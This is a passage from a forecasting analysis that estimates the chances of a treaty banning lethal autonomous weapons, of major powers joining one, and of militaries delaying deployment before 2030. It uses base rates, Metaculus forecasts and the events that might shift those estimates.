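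A treaty outside the CCW is much more likely, because supporters would not need those two governments. Governments have twice written a treaty elsewhere after CCW members failed to ban a weapon, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. No such treaty followed the CCW's failure to agree on anti-vehicle mines in 2006 or on autonomous weapons in 2021. Two successes in four cases give a probability of (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50 per cent.

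The estimate is lower because supporters have hesitated for years. After the failure in 2021, a campaigner told Fortune (2021) that the "60-odd countries" in favour of a ban should decide whether to start a parallel process. Human Rights Watch had also raised the possibility of a standalone treaty. Five years later, governments had still not begun negotiating one. The new CCW mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

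If they give up on the CCW then, they will have about two years left, which is long enough. Canada's invitation of October 1996 led to a finished mine treaty in less than a year. The obvious leaders are the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation before the review conference, including Austria, which drafted the mine treaty. They would still have to agree on what to ban, because their proposal did not specify any prohibitions (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

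The United States, Russia and China joined none of the three recent treaties that other governments wrote without them, on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule gives a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent, chance that at least one would join a fourth. Multiplying by a 30 per cent chance that the treaty exists gives a 6 per cent chance that at least one joins. The true chance is probably lower, because a treaty adopted in 2029 or 2030 would leave little time for ratification. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also observes that the countries reluctant to accept a binding agreement are those that have the technology. The estimate excludes national laws, such as the US Senate's proposed ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

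Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have reached a similar conclusion. In October 2025, 48 forecasters answering a question from 2021 gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031, down from a median of 11 per cent in December 2024. Signing is easier than becoming bound, since a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. However, the question leaves out Russia and China.

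A delay is more likely than a treaty because only one government has to hold back. The estimate counts a delay only if good evidence shows that a military could have fielded the weapon but held back for moral or legal reasons. The ten biggest military spenders include Germany, Britain, France and Japan, which have critical publics and are not fighting a major war. If each had a 36 per cent chance of such a delay and decided independently, the chance of at least one delay would be 84 per cent (1 − (7/11)⁴). But they watch the same wars and influence each other, so the real figure should be between 36 and 84 per cent. It is probably nearer the lower end, because some of them may not have the weapon ready before 2030 and others may hold back for technical reasons alone.

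Germany is the most likely country to delay. Its defence ministry promised in 2020 that a human would always decide whether to fire, and the software in its new HX-2 drones already proposes targets. If the German army keeps requiring human approval for a year after it has software it would otherwise trust, that will count as a delay. The delay may have little effect on how wars are fought, because the armies most likely to use these weapons in battle soon are also the least likely to wait.

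On a 2025 Metaculus question, the median forecast for when a G-20 country would first field fully autonomous lethal weapons was May 2031. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037. Only seventeen people took part, and the result depends heavily on what counts as "fully autonomous". Decades ago China, a G-20 member, bought the Israeli Harpy, which chooses its own radar targets. The recent reports about Russian drones suggest that weapons could meet even a stricter definition well before 2031, although proof may emerge only after they are fielded.

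### What would change the estimates

An atrocity that investigators could trace to autonomous targeting would help the campaign most. Norway started the process for a treaty on cluster munitions months after Israel used them in Lebanon in 2006. A similar shock might raise the chance of a treaty outside the CCW to 40–60 per cent. It would also make democratic governments slower to field the weapons, but would probably have little effect on Russia.

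Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's mid-2026 forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 per cent by then. The forecasters more often expected the cause to be a failure of critical infrastructure or a cyberattack than a military system, so the chance of a weapon killing that many people by 2031 is much smaller. A smaller massacre could still change opinion, but people would first have to establish that no human had approved it.

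Generals might delay autonomous targeting sooner after it accidentally killed their own soldiers than after an atrocity. Officers became warier of automation after Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. If an autonomous drone killed a platoon of its own side, commanders could restore human approval within days, without a treaty. Ethical objections would not be the cause of this delay, and better recognition software or a radio signal that identifies friendly troops could soon end it.

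An end to the war in Ukraine would reduce the pressure to experiment with autonomous targeting. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. With a ceasefire, European governments might feel able to wait, and the chance of a year's delay among the ten biggest spenders might rise by five or ten percentage points. But Russia and Ukraine would keep their software, combat footage and factories, and companies that had lost their wartime customers would look for buyers abroad. A treaty would also be easier to agree on in peacetime, but it might not hold in the next war. Governments agreed on submarine rules between the two world wars and broke them when the second began.

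A workable means of verification would matter most for the United States, Russia and China. It would have to show that a person had approved a strike without revealing how the weapon recognises its targets. One possibility is a sealed recorder that signs each approval with a cryptographic key and sends out a copy before impact, but it would have to work despite jamming and self-destruction. Even a perfect recorder would not make these governments want a ban, but a government that already preferred to keep people in control could use it to check whether its enemies were doing so too. Mainly for that reason, it might raise the chance of a treaty prohibition binding one of the three by 2030 to between 5 and 10 per cent.
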